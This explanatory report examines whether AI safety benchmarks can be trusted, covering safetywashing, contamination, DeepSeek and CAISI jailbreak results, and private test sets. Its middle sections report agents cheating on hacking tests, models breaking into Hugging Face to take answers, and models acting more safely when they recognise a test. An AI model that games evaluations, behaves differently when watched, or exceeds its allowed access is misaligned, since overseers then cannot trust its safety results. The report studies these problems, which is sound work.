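| TruthfulQA | It avoids popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to bypass its training | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It avoids social stereotypes | −0.37 |
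| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was about 0.68, so QuALITY, ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as closely correlated with general capability as capability benchmarks were, on average, with one another. A developer could expect a higher score on all three just from training a larger model. The study included QuALITY because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI systems with more knowledge than their supervisors.

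ETHICS and the sycophancy test show that knowing what is right and doing it can go in different directions as models improve. The choice of metric matters too. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and researchers sometimes measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. For answers given with confidence c that are right a share a of the time, the score is the average of

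(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The Brier score has two parts. The first measures calibration, but the second depends only on accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident and one that is right 60% of the time when it is 60% confident are both perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better). Among chat models, good Brier scores correlated with accuracy at about 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration alone.

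Ren and colleagues also give an example of safetywashing. BBQ's makers included questions whose answers are clear from the text as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind has reported them as a measure of safety.

Correlating safety scores with capability can't show why the two rise together. The companies that spend the most on training may also spend the most on safety, which would produce a correlation even if the benchmark measured safety perfectly. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

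### Later tests of the claim

The models in that study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now several generations old, and later results are mixed. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, measures honesty separately from knowledge. The researchers pressured a model to make a false statement, then asked it neutral questions about the same fact to find out which answer it consistently gave without pressure. They counted the statement as a lie if it contradicted that answer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the honesty result, because a model with no consistent answer to a question can't be counted as lying about it, and weaker models probably have fewer consistent answers.

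Wang and colleagues found weaker relationships, which changed as they added models. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 among 41. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 among 40. Chance could explain both changes, so these figures are poor evidence for any general rule. Models from different developers also differed in safety when their capability scores were similar. This suggests that developers' choices matter, though the study wasn't designed to show cause and effect.

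Two benchmarks from 2026 gave different results on whether more capable models are safer. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 recent models on scenarios about human rights. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, models that were better at following instructions generally behaved more safely. That comparison left out runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so weak agents weren't counted as safe just because they failed.

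### When capability makes a model safer

The *LPS-Bench* result supports an obvious reply to Ren and colleagues, that greater capability can make a model safer. A model that knows more medicine should recommend fewer dangerous doses, and an agent that understands instructions better should delete fewer files by mistake. Patients benefit whether the improvement came from a safety team or a larger training run. A hospital that wants to know how often a model gives dangerous advice has no reason to discount a relevant score just because it also tracks capability.

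Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems have fewer accidents, but they deny that this makes AI safer overall, because the same knowledge of biology that helps a doctor can help someone make a weapon. They also want safety researchers to concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve. For that purpose, the correlation between capability and safety scores matters, because a developer that claims credit for safety work needs to show what the work added. It could test the same model before and after a safety measure, or compare models of equal capability.

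Fewer failures per task also don't guarantee fewer failures in total, because people give capable systems more to do. If a new agent makes half as many dangerous mistakes per task as the old one, but its users give it ten times as many tasks, it will make five times as many dangerous mistakes in total.

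## Models that recognise a test or find its answers

While a test is running, an agent with web access may find published answers, which inflates its capability score. A model may also recognise the test and behave better than it would in real use, which makes it look safer than it is.

### Answers found during the test

Keeping test questions out of training data doesn't help if a model can look up the answers while it works. CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, calls this "solution contamination". It can affect even a benchmark that is newer than the model.

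BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that an improved detector had flagged 11 answers that Claude Opus 4.6, working as a team of agents, had drawn from benchmark materials. In two cases, the model had first identified the benchmark. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 questions again. The model still got eight right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

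Estimates for Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, vary much more. Many of the puzzles have walkthroughs online. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's past test logs and found that an agent had solved the puzzle by cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs. The rate was 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. Hamin and Edelman describe both figures as lower bounds.

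For *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models once on each of 23 Cybench puzzles, with web search available and no rule against looking up solutions. They reported that 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating.

Part of the gap arises because CAISI counted successful cheating as a share of all logs, including failures, while Dreadnode counted it as a share of passes. As a share of all 506 runs, Dreadnode's rate is 15.4%, still about 50 times CAISI's.

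The remaining gap has several likely causes:

- Dreadnode marked a pass as cheated if the agent had searched for the puzzle or its competition by name, even if the search hadn't supplied the answer. CAISI counted only solutions that resulted from cheating, and people confirmed each one.
- Dreadnode gave every agent a dedicated search tool. The agents CAISI caught had used general programming tools to reach the web.
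- CAISI's logs came from older models. The only ones it caught cheating successfully on Cybench were OpenAI's o3, once, and GPT-5, three times.

The word "cheating" is also debatable when nobody has forbidden searching. In both audits, it means that the score no longer reflects hacking skill, whatever the model "intended". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for attempts to break the rules or go beyond the task in its own hacking tests. Its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined made such attempts. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder.

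Dreadnode also tested whether instructions reduce cheating. In one version of the prompt, it told agents to solve the puzzle legitimately. In a harsher version, it listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

| Instruction | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Passes that involved cheating | Share of puzzles solved without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 78 of 210 | 26.1% |
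| Solve it legitimately | 18.6% | 30 of 204 | 36.0% |
| Cheating means failure | 8.5% | 11 of 185 | 34.4% |

With no instruction, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between that figure and 26.1% to cheating. But the models solved more puzzles without cheating when told to work legitimately, so they could have solved some of the puzzles they cheated on. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles with no instruction, only 8 of them without cheating. Told to work legitimately, it passed 20, all without cheating. The models could probably have passed nearer 35% without cheating, which would mean that cheating inflated the score by about 6 or 7 points. Individual results are noisy, because two runs of the same model can differ by about four puzzles by chance.

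An inflated hacking score makes a model look more dangerous than it is. That error is fairly safe when a developer is deciding whether the model is too dangerous to release, but serious when a company is choosing a model to test its own defences. Cheating can also do direct harm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity test and taken benchmark answers.

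### How well models recognise a test

Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test or from real use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. They asked each model up to five questions per transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to come from someone with a genuine need. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. A random test transcript scored higher than a random real one 76% of the time with the weakest models and 89% with the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6. Guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did better than that company's older ones.

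An earlier study by Needham and colleagues used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources to test whether models could recognise an evaluation. According to Li and colleagues, its best results were 83% overall and 95% on transcripts of agents at work. Open models seem to be weaker at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 37 open models did better than chance, and the best reached 71%.

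These figures show what models can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues treat theirs as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly.

Researchers can also count how often a model mentions being in a test without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that this rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results seemed unreliable.

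### Why famous question sets are easy to recognise

A model has more ways to recognise a published question set than a new one. The questions may be in its training data. Even if developers filter out the set itself, the data may still include papers and forum posts that explain what the benchmark is for and quote examples from it. Thousands of papers cite AdvBench and HarmBench, for example.

A question's format can also suggest that it is a test. Among other things, Li and colleagues asked models whether the person asking already seemed to know what a good answer would be, and whether a subtle mistake would hurt anyone. A multiple-choice question looks like a test on both counts. A one-line request for help with identity theft, with no background or follow-up, also looks unlike most real conversations. Evaluators can't easily disguise these features in a fixed set, because changing the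 questions would spoil the comparison with earlier models.

*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, provides some evidence that the format of a test affects how often models suspect they are being tested. Where researchers could read a model's reasoning on hazardous tasks, the reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 19% of single exchanges but only 6% of longer episodes in which the model controlled a simulated robot. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

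Models also mistake real use for tests. In a side experiment by Li and colleagues, six models classed real sessions with coding agents as tests about half the time. A model that is equally likely to think it is being tested in both settings might behave equally well in both. A safety score becomes misleading when the model is more likely to think so during a test than in real use, and changes its behaviour as a result.

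Suppose a model helps with 1% of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of benchmark questions and 50% of real conversations, it will help with 1.4% of harmful requests on the benchmark and 3% in real conversations. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the 1.4% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 3%.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

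Some of the best evidence comes from changing a model's internal activity. Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become stronger during alignment training, including some associated with fake or suspicious content. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that the model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. But suppressing a pattern for "suspicious content" might also make a model less wary of requests that really are suspicious, which alone could increase misbehaviour.

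The kind of test a model identifies also affects its behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on a set of safety prompts. When the reasoning described a prompt as a test of instruction-following, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it described the prompt as a test of the model's limits. The researchers then inserted such descriptions into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 insertions shifted compliance in the expected direction, so the descriptions seem to have influenced the model's response, not just reflected what it was going to do anyway. Test awareness can therefore make a model look more or less safe. However, a model is more likely to treat a list of openly criminal requests as a test of its limits.

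Other results are weaker or mixed:

- In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The more obvious hazards may have prompted both the suspicion and the caution. In one episode the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, then carried out the unsafe instruction anyway.
- Nayan and colleagues changed how they framed HarmBench requests and found significant effects in 21 of 140 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about seven at the usual 5% threshold. How well a model detected tests was mostly a poor guide to how much its behaviour changed.
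- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test.

The last result is reassuring only if models that recognise a test mention it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it, and a model can recognise a test and act on that without mentioning it. If a model recognises every test but mentions this only in some runs, comparing those runs with the rest can show no difference, even if recognition has improved its behaviour in all of them.

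### The low cheating rates of the newest models

In December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety results that includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a file that another team was using.

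Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports cheating rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs.

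The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance, and it is good evidence that the leading models cheat less in situations like these. The models faced the same scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. The result also fits AISI's view that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model.

An average cheating rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios doesn't show how often models cheat elsewhere. A model would get the same average if it cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the others. Even if a model never cheated in 25 independently chosen scenarios, we could only be 95% confident that it is prone to cheating in no more than 11% of the situations those scenarios represent. Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In Dreadnode's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65% of puzzles when nobody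 had told it not to, and on none when threatened with failure.

Keeping the scenarios private does not stop a model from recognising that they are tests. Kouremetis and colleagues cite research by Højmark and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what a grader wants and less sensitive to what users or developers want. A model that has learned that graders penalise cheating might avoid cheating only when it suspects a grader is watching. It would then get the same low score for cheating as a model that never cheats.

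OpenAI has some evidence that its models have really improved. It reports in the GPT-6 Astra system card that Astra, an earlier model in the same series, took fewer destructive or unauthorised actions than GPT-5.6 Sol in realistic browsing and office settings. But those were tests too, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same card that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning. Checking a sample of agents' ordinary work for customers would measure improvement more directly, although outsiders would need the kind of access discussed in a later section.

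## Safety claims between parties that do not trust each other

Rival companies, rival governments, and developers and their critics often make safety claims that the other side has reason to doubt. Each party says its own system is safe but withholds something the others would need to check this, such as the model, the test questions or the test logs.

### How much a pass should change a sceptic's mind

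Suppose a sceptic thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The system then passes a test that safe systems pass 95% of the time and unsafe ones 20% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(safe, given a pass) = (0.5 × 0.95)/(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.83

The sceptic's belief that the system is safe should rise from 50% to 83%. If developers can game the test, by training on similar questions or publishing the best of many runs, so that unsafe systems pass 90% of the time instead of 20%, that belief should rise only to 51%.

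The two sides may disagree about which figure to use. A developer that knows it did no special preparation can reasonably use 20%, while a rival with no way of knowing this may assume 90%. They can then reach 83% and 51% from the same score without either making a mistake in reasoning.

The parties may also start from different beliefs about safety. After the ungamed test, someone who began at 10% should move to 35%, and someone who began at 90% should move to 98%. After the gamed test, they should move only to 10.5% and 90.5%, which leaves them still 80 points apart.

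### Why a failure can still count

In the ungamed test, safe systems fail 5% of the time and unsafe ones 80%, so a failure cuts the sceptic's belief that the system is safe from 50% to 6%. With gaming, unsafe systems fail only 10% of the time, and a failure cuts that belief only to 33%. Gaming therefore weakens failures as evidence too, but a failure still lowers the sceptic's belief by 17 percentage points, while a pass raises it by 1.

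Failures are often easier to verify as well. A critic who gets a harmful reply from a public model can publish the prompt and let other people try it.

This asymmetry holds only if safe systems fail less often than unsafe ones. Suppose the developers of safe systems ignore the test and pass 95% of the time, while the developers of unsafe ones train hard for it and pass 99% of the time. A pass would then lower the sceptic's belief slightly, to 49%, and a failure would raise it to 83%, because safe systems would account for most of the failures.

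A tester can also want a system to fail. If a hostile tester picks the questions and the conditions, safe systems might fail 60% of the time and unsafe ones 95%. A failure would lower the sceptic's belief that the system is safe only from 50% to 39%, but a pass would raise it to 89%. In general, a result is stronger evidence when it goes against the interests of whoever published it.

### Whether gaming is cheap and reputation deters it

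The 51% figure assumes that nearly every developer of an unsafe system games the test successfully. If only half of them do, unsafe systems pass 55% of the time, and a pass raises belief that a system is safe to 63%. If one in ten does, a pass raises that belief to 78%, not far below the original 83%.

Gaming a fixed test seems easy, judging by how little training Anthropic needed to cut misbehaviour in its blackmail scenarios. Preparing a model for a long simulated task is probably harder, because the model has to behave well at many points.

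Concern for reputation should deter some developers from gaming benchmarks, since a company that plans to sell models for years has a lot to lose if it is exposed. But this deterrent works only if exposure is likely, and outsiders can rarely prove that a developer prepared a closed model for a test. It also does nothing to prevent accidental score inflation, such as from the leak of GPQA questions into Soofi S.

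### What a published score leaves out

A sceptic who has only a score usually cannot see:

- Which model ran. One name can cover several versions. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), an American test of an open-weight Chinese model, CAISI ran a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the set-up.
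- What the model trained on. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek has not fully disclosed how it acquired the data that turned its V3 model into R1. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a page about a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, lists the collection of its training data as "Undisclosed". Leading American developers keep their training data private too.
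- How many runs the publisher discarded. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance instead of choosing them by their results. That is good practice, but a distrustful reader has to take CAISI's word for it.
- Which harness the tester used. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Even one evaluator's figures can shift. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, but the figure is 24% in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), dated two weeks later.
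- Whether the public gets the system that earned the score.

The last item explains much of the best-documented dispute between a Chinese developer and the US government.

### DeepSeek's filter and the American jailbreak test

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek concludes that its R1 model is about as safe as other leading models. R1 averaged 95.0% on six public safety benchmarks, compared with 94.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 93.6% for OpenAI's o1.

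R1 averaged 95.0% with a filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. The filter checks each user's message against a list of keywords and, if it finds a match, sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3, which decides whether to withdraw the reply. People who download R1 don't get this filter. Without it, R1 averaged 85.9%, and its HarmBench score fell from 89.3% to 35.0%.

DeepSeek blames R1's weak HarmBench results on requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics. These make up a quarter of HarmBench's text requests, so even if R1 failed all of them, they would account for only 25 of the 65 points it lost. Visible reasoning explains some of the rest, because R1's score rose from 35% to 58.0% when DeepSeek hid the reasoning. If DeepSeek used the standard text requests, neither explanation accounts for at least 17 of the lost points.

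DeepSeek also tested R1 against jailbreaks. It wrote 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English translation, and attached them at random to jailbreak instructions from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o judged the replies.

In September 2025 the US government published its own test. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, a later version of R1, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models rather than DeepSeek's own service.

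| System | Harmful replies under jailbreaks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without the filter | 85.9% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| R1-0528, downloaded | 94% | NIST |
| R1 with the filter | 4.3% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| GPT-4o | 30.4% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.2% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| o1 | 12.1% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| American reference models | 8% | NIST |

The two sets of tests used different prompts, judges and model versions, so small differences between their results mean little. But both found that most jailbreaks work on R1 without a filter. DeepSeek had no reason to exaggerate that weakness, so its figure of 85.9% makes the American figure of 94% much more believable. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) also found that the models handled direct harmful requests well but were vulnerable to jailbreaks.

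The headline claims conflict because they describe different systems. The 4.3% is relevant to someone using DeepSeek's app, while the 85.9% or the 94% is relevant to a company that downloads R1 and adds no protection. DeepSeek advises such companies to add a similar filter.

With the filter on, R1 gave harmful replies to 4.3% of the jailbreaks, compared with 8.5% of the original questions. Refusals rose from 27.3% to 87.3%, probably because the wording of the jailbreaks helped trigger the filter. A jailbreak that avoids the listed keywords might therefore get harmful replies much more often than 4.3% of the time.

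### Objections to the American test

The American evaluator has a stake in the results as well. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" in the announcement. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Congressman Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

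Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, one of the sharpest criticisms of the evaluation, calls it a political attack on open science. Hartford makes "uncensored" models and so also has an interest in how people judge open models with few safeguards.

Hartford rightly objects that outsiders can't reproduce results on CAISI's private benchmarks, and that a test counting only Chinese Communist Party narratives can't show whether American models have political biases of their own. The complaint that CAISI left out other open models is weaker, because CAISI included OpenAI's gpt-oss. But the announcement combines the American jailbreak results into one figure, so readers can't see how gpt-oss did.

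Hartford attributes the jailbreak result to lower spending on safety training. That may be the cause, but the downloaded model is just as easy to misuse.

### Later tests of Chinese models

CAISI's later reports suggest that it does not publish only results that make Chinese models look bad. In December 2025 it reported that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems, ahead of GPT-5 at 91.8%. That report covered capability and political censorship but gave no jailbreak results.

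In spring 2026, DeepSeek and CAISI reached different conclusions about how capable DeepSeek V4 Pro was. DeepSeek's figures put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two sides had mostly chosen different tests. False numbers are an unlikely explanation, because CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond. V4 Pro scored 90% on that test and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 60%.

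That pattern could mean V4 Pro's developers prepared it for public benchmarks. But both models scored close to the maximum on GPQA Diamond, which leaves little room for a gap, and V4 Pro also trailed on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI has made public.

The choice of unit adds to the confusion. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' best models at around 3% in October. A 3% average gap and a lag of several months can both be accurate if many of the tests are nearly saturated.

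GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, is the more useful case for safety. Z.ai had published no results on safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to hijacking by hidden instructions. CAISI tried the best of 31 public attacks in each hijacking scenario and never succeeded, although attacks that it adapted to the model did better. A sceptic who had taken Z.ai's silence as a sign of bad results would therefore have been wrong about hijacking. CAISI's finding is fairly strong evidence because it had little political reason to publish a perfect result for a Chinese model.

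How often GLM-5.2 refused harmful requests depended on the kind of test. It refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on software. A developer could have published the first result as a good safety score, and readers could not have predicted the second result from it.

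In the safeguard comparison, CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on and the Chinese models with no filter added. That matches what customers get if they use an American service or run a Chinese model themselves. The comparison doesn't show which company trained its model better, and CAISI warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results.

British testers reached similar conclusions about ability. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, and CAISI's comparison implies about four. In July the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and that it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. They called the assessment preliminary, and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability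 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Britain is an American ally, so its agreement may not persuade a reader in Beijing, but it makes a simple error by one agency less likely.

### How both governments use the results

Associated Press (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry dismissed as groundless American accusations that Chinese AI companies had copied abilities from American models, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. The ministry was not responding to the safety tests. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) translates an American think tank's report into Chinese and adds an introduction that describes the report's "security threats" as a way to lobby for action against China. The introduction may be right about the motive, but a biased tester can still get a correct result, and anyone who doubts a jailbreak rate for an open model can download the model and measure it.

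The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee argued in a joint report that Chinese models can differ from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If so, a good result on an ordinary test should provide little reassurance. But a test that can't detect a danger also provides no evidence that the danger exists, so that claim needs other evidence. By Bayes' rule, if failing a test would lower belief in a model's safety, passing it must raise that belief at least a little.

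*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports research that found Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months. Hidden differences are a problem in both countries, so a sceptic in either has the same reason to doubt the other side's good scores.

### Claims by Western developers

American companies also test their rivals. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (September 2026) that simple techniques got around the safeguards of Z.ai's next model between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai.

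Outside evidence supports the finding about GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which the model refused none of the offensive tasks. Z.ai had delayed the model's release by two weeks for extra safety testing and did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The delay shows that the company did some testing but does not reveal the results.

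Fasano and colleagues also conclude that GLM-5.3 is nearly as good at building attacks as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. This finding is more credible because a company has no obvious commercial reason to praise a cheaper rival. But the finding also supports Anthropic's argument that such abilities are dangerous and need safeguards.

The claim about Claude is harder for Z.ai or anyone else to check. Outsiders can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the attacks, but they can reach Claude only through services where Anthropic controls the safeguards and can change them. Anthropic also chose the attacks, and it knows its defences well. A result of zero against simple techniques is good evidence that those techniques don't work, but weak evidence about attacks from someone who has studied Claude for months. In DeepSeek's tests the year before, 26.2% of jailbreak prompts got a harmful reply from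 Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model is much older, and DeepSeek had its own interest in the result, so the figure doesn't refute Anthropic's claim about newer models, but it shows how much a safety result can depend on who picks the model and the attacks.

Other Western results support narrower conclusions than readers may draw from them. OpenAI's alignment results for GPT-6 Astra mostly compare it with earlier OpenAI models, so they can't show that Astra is safer than its competitors or safe enough for a particular use. Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate should have done little to persuade a sceptic, because training on similar scenarios could produce that rate whether or not the model's behaviour improved more broadly.

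Academic critics find the same gap between results and conclusions across the field. Yu and colleagues argue that safety reporting often confuses resistance to specific prompts with safety in general. They recommend calling a measured failure rate an "observed frequency" rather than a probability, so that readers don't take it as a forecast. They also want benchmark makers to state which risks a test leaves out. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed stated such limits explicitly. This matters because an average can hide a weak result. Without the filter, DeepSeek's R1 still averaged 85.9% across six benchmarks, despite scoring 35.0% on HarmBench.

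## Tests that a sceptic could check

Some test designs let an outsider check part of a safety claim instead of taking the developer's word. They rarely remove the need for trust, but most shift it to an evaluator, a chip maker or the programmers who wrote the checking software. A sceptic may find any of these easier to trust than a rival.

### Hidden questions

A private test set contains questions that the evaluator keeps secret from developers. The data company Scale AI kept some of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks hidden when it released the rest. MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades models on hidden prompts in its AILuminate safety benchmark and gives developers a separate set for practice. Web crawlers can't collect unpublished questions, so private test sets prevent the most common kind of accidental contamination.

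If the hidden and public questions are equally hard, a much lower score on the hidden ones suggests that the model trained on the public ones. Equal scores do not rule out such training. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, its score rose about as much on the other half, so hiding that half would not have revealed the training. To detect shallow generalisation, an evaluator needs hidden questions from different writers or sources.

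Testing a closed model also exposes the questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the evaluator has to send every question to the developer's servers, where the company can record it. Scale AI therefore excludes models from its SEAL leaderboards, which use private questions, if their developers may have seen the prompts this way. NIST avoids the problem in its face-recognition tests by running vendors' software itself on images the vendors never see. To be tested the same way, an AI company would have to hand over its model's parameters, which are among its most valuable secrets.

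Readers of a private leaderboard also have to trust whoever runs it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) notes that Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while also ranking their models. A company that sells training data and runs a leaderboard has an incentive to favour its clients. Even if it resists that incentive, the people who write its training data may, when judging models, prefer answers that resemble their own.

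Bansal and Maini simulated this with two imaginary data companies, using GPT-4o in place of one company's experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the other's. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. Both copies then responded to 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged the responses. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude chose the copy trained on its own 60.9% of the time. On a scale like Chatbot Arena's, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers was 7 points ahead when GPT-4o judged and 81 points behind when Claude judged.

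The choice of judge reversed the ranking, but the experiment can't show which judge was biased, because the copy trained on Claude's answers might really have been better or worse. The reported self-bias figures, 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, are the same difference of 93 verdicts divided by different totals. The judges were also AI models rather than people, and Bansal and Maini saw no sign of the effect in SEAL's actual rankings.

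Truong and colleagues suggest hiding a benchmark's content (its questions, answers and scoring details) while publishing its design (what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does). They compare this to the SAT, the American university entrance test. Its owner keeps current questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

Publishing a benchmark's design can reveal a bias that readers couldn't detect from the scores. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. That puts those five at a disadvantage against any new model. In an extreme case, two models could each solve half of all possible questions, but if organisers kept only questions that the first solved and the second failed, the first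 would score 100% and the second zero.

There is also a case for hiding some of the scoring rules. Truong and colleagues cite an economic model by Ederer and colleagues in which an evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting the results. A developer that dislikes risk and doesn't know the weights will spread its effort across everything the evaluator might reward, rather than concentrating on whatever counts most, as it could if it knew them.

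### Fresh questions

An evaluator can also replace questions before models have time to learn them. Truong and colleagues cite an early finding that GPT-4 solved all ten easy CodeForces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The LiveBench benchmark changes its questions monthly and publishes them after use, to keep old questions from giving models that kind of advantage.

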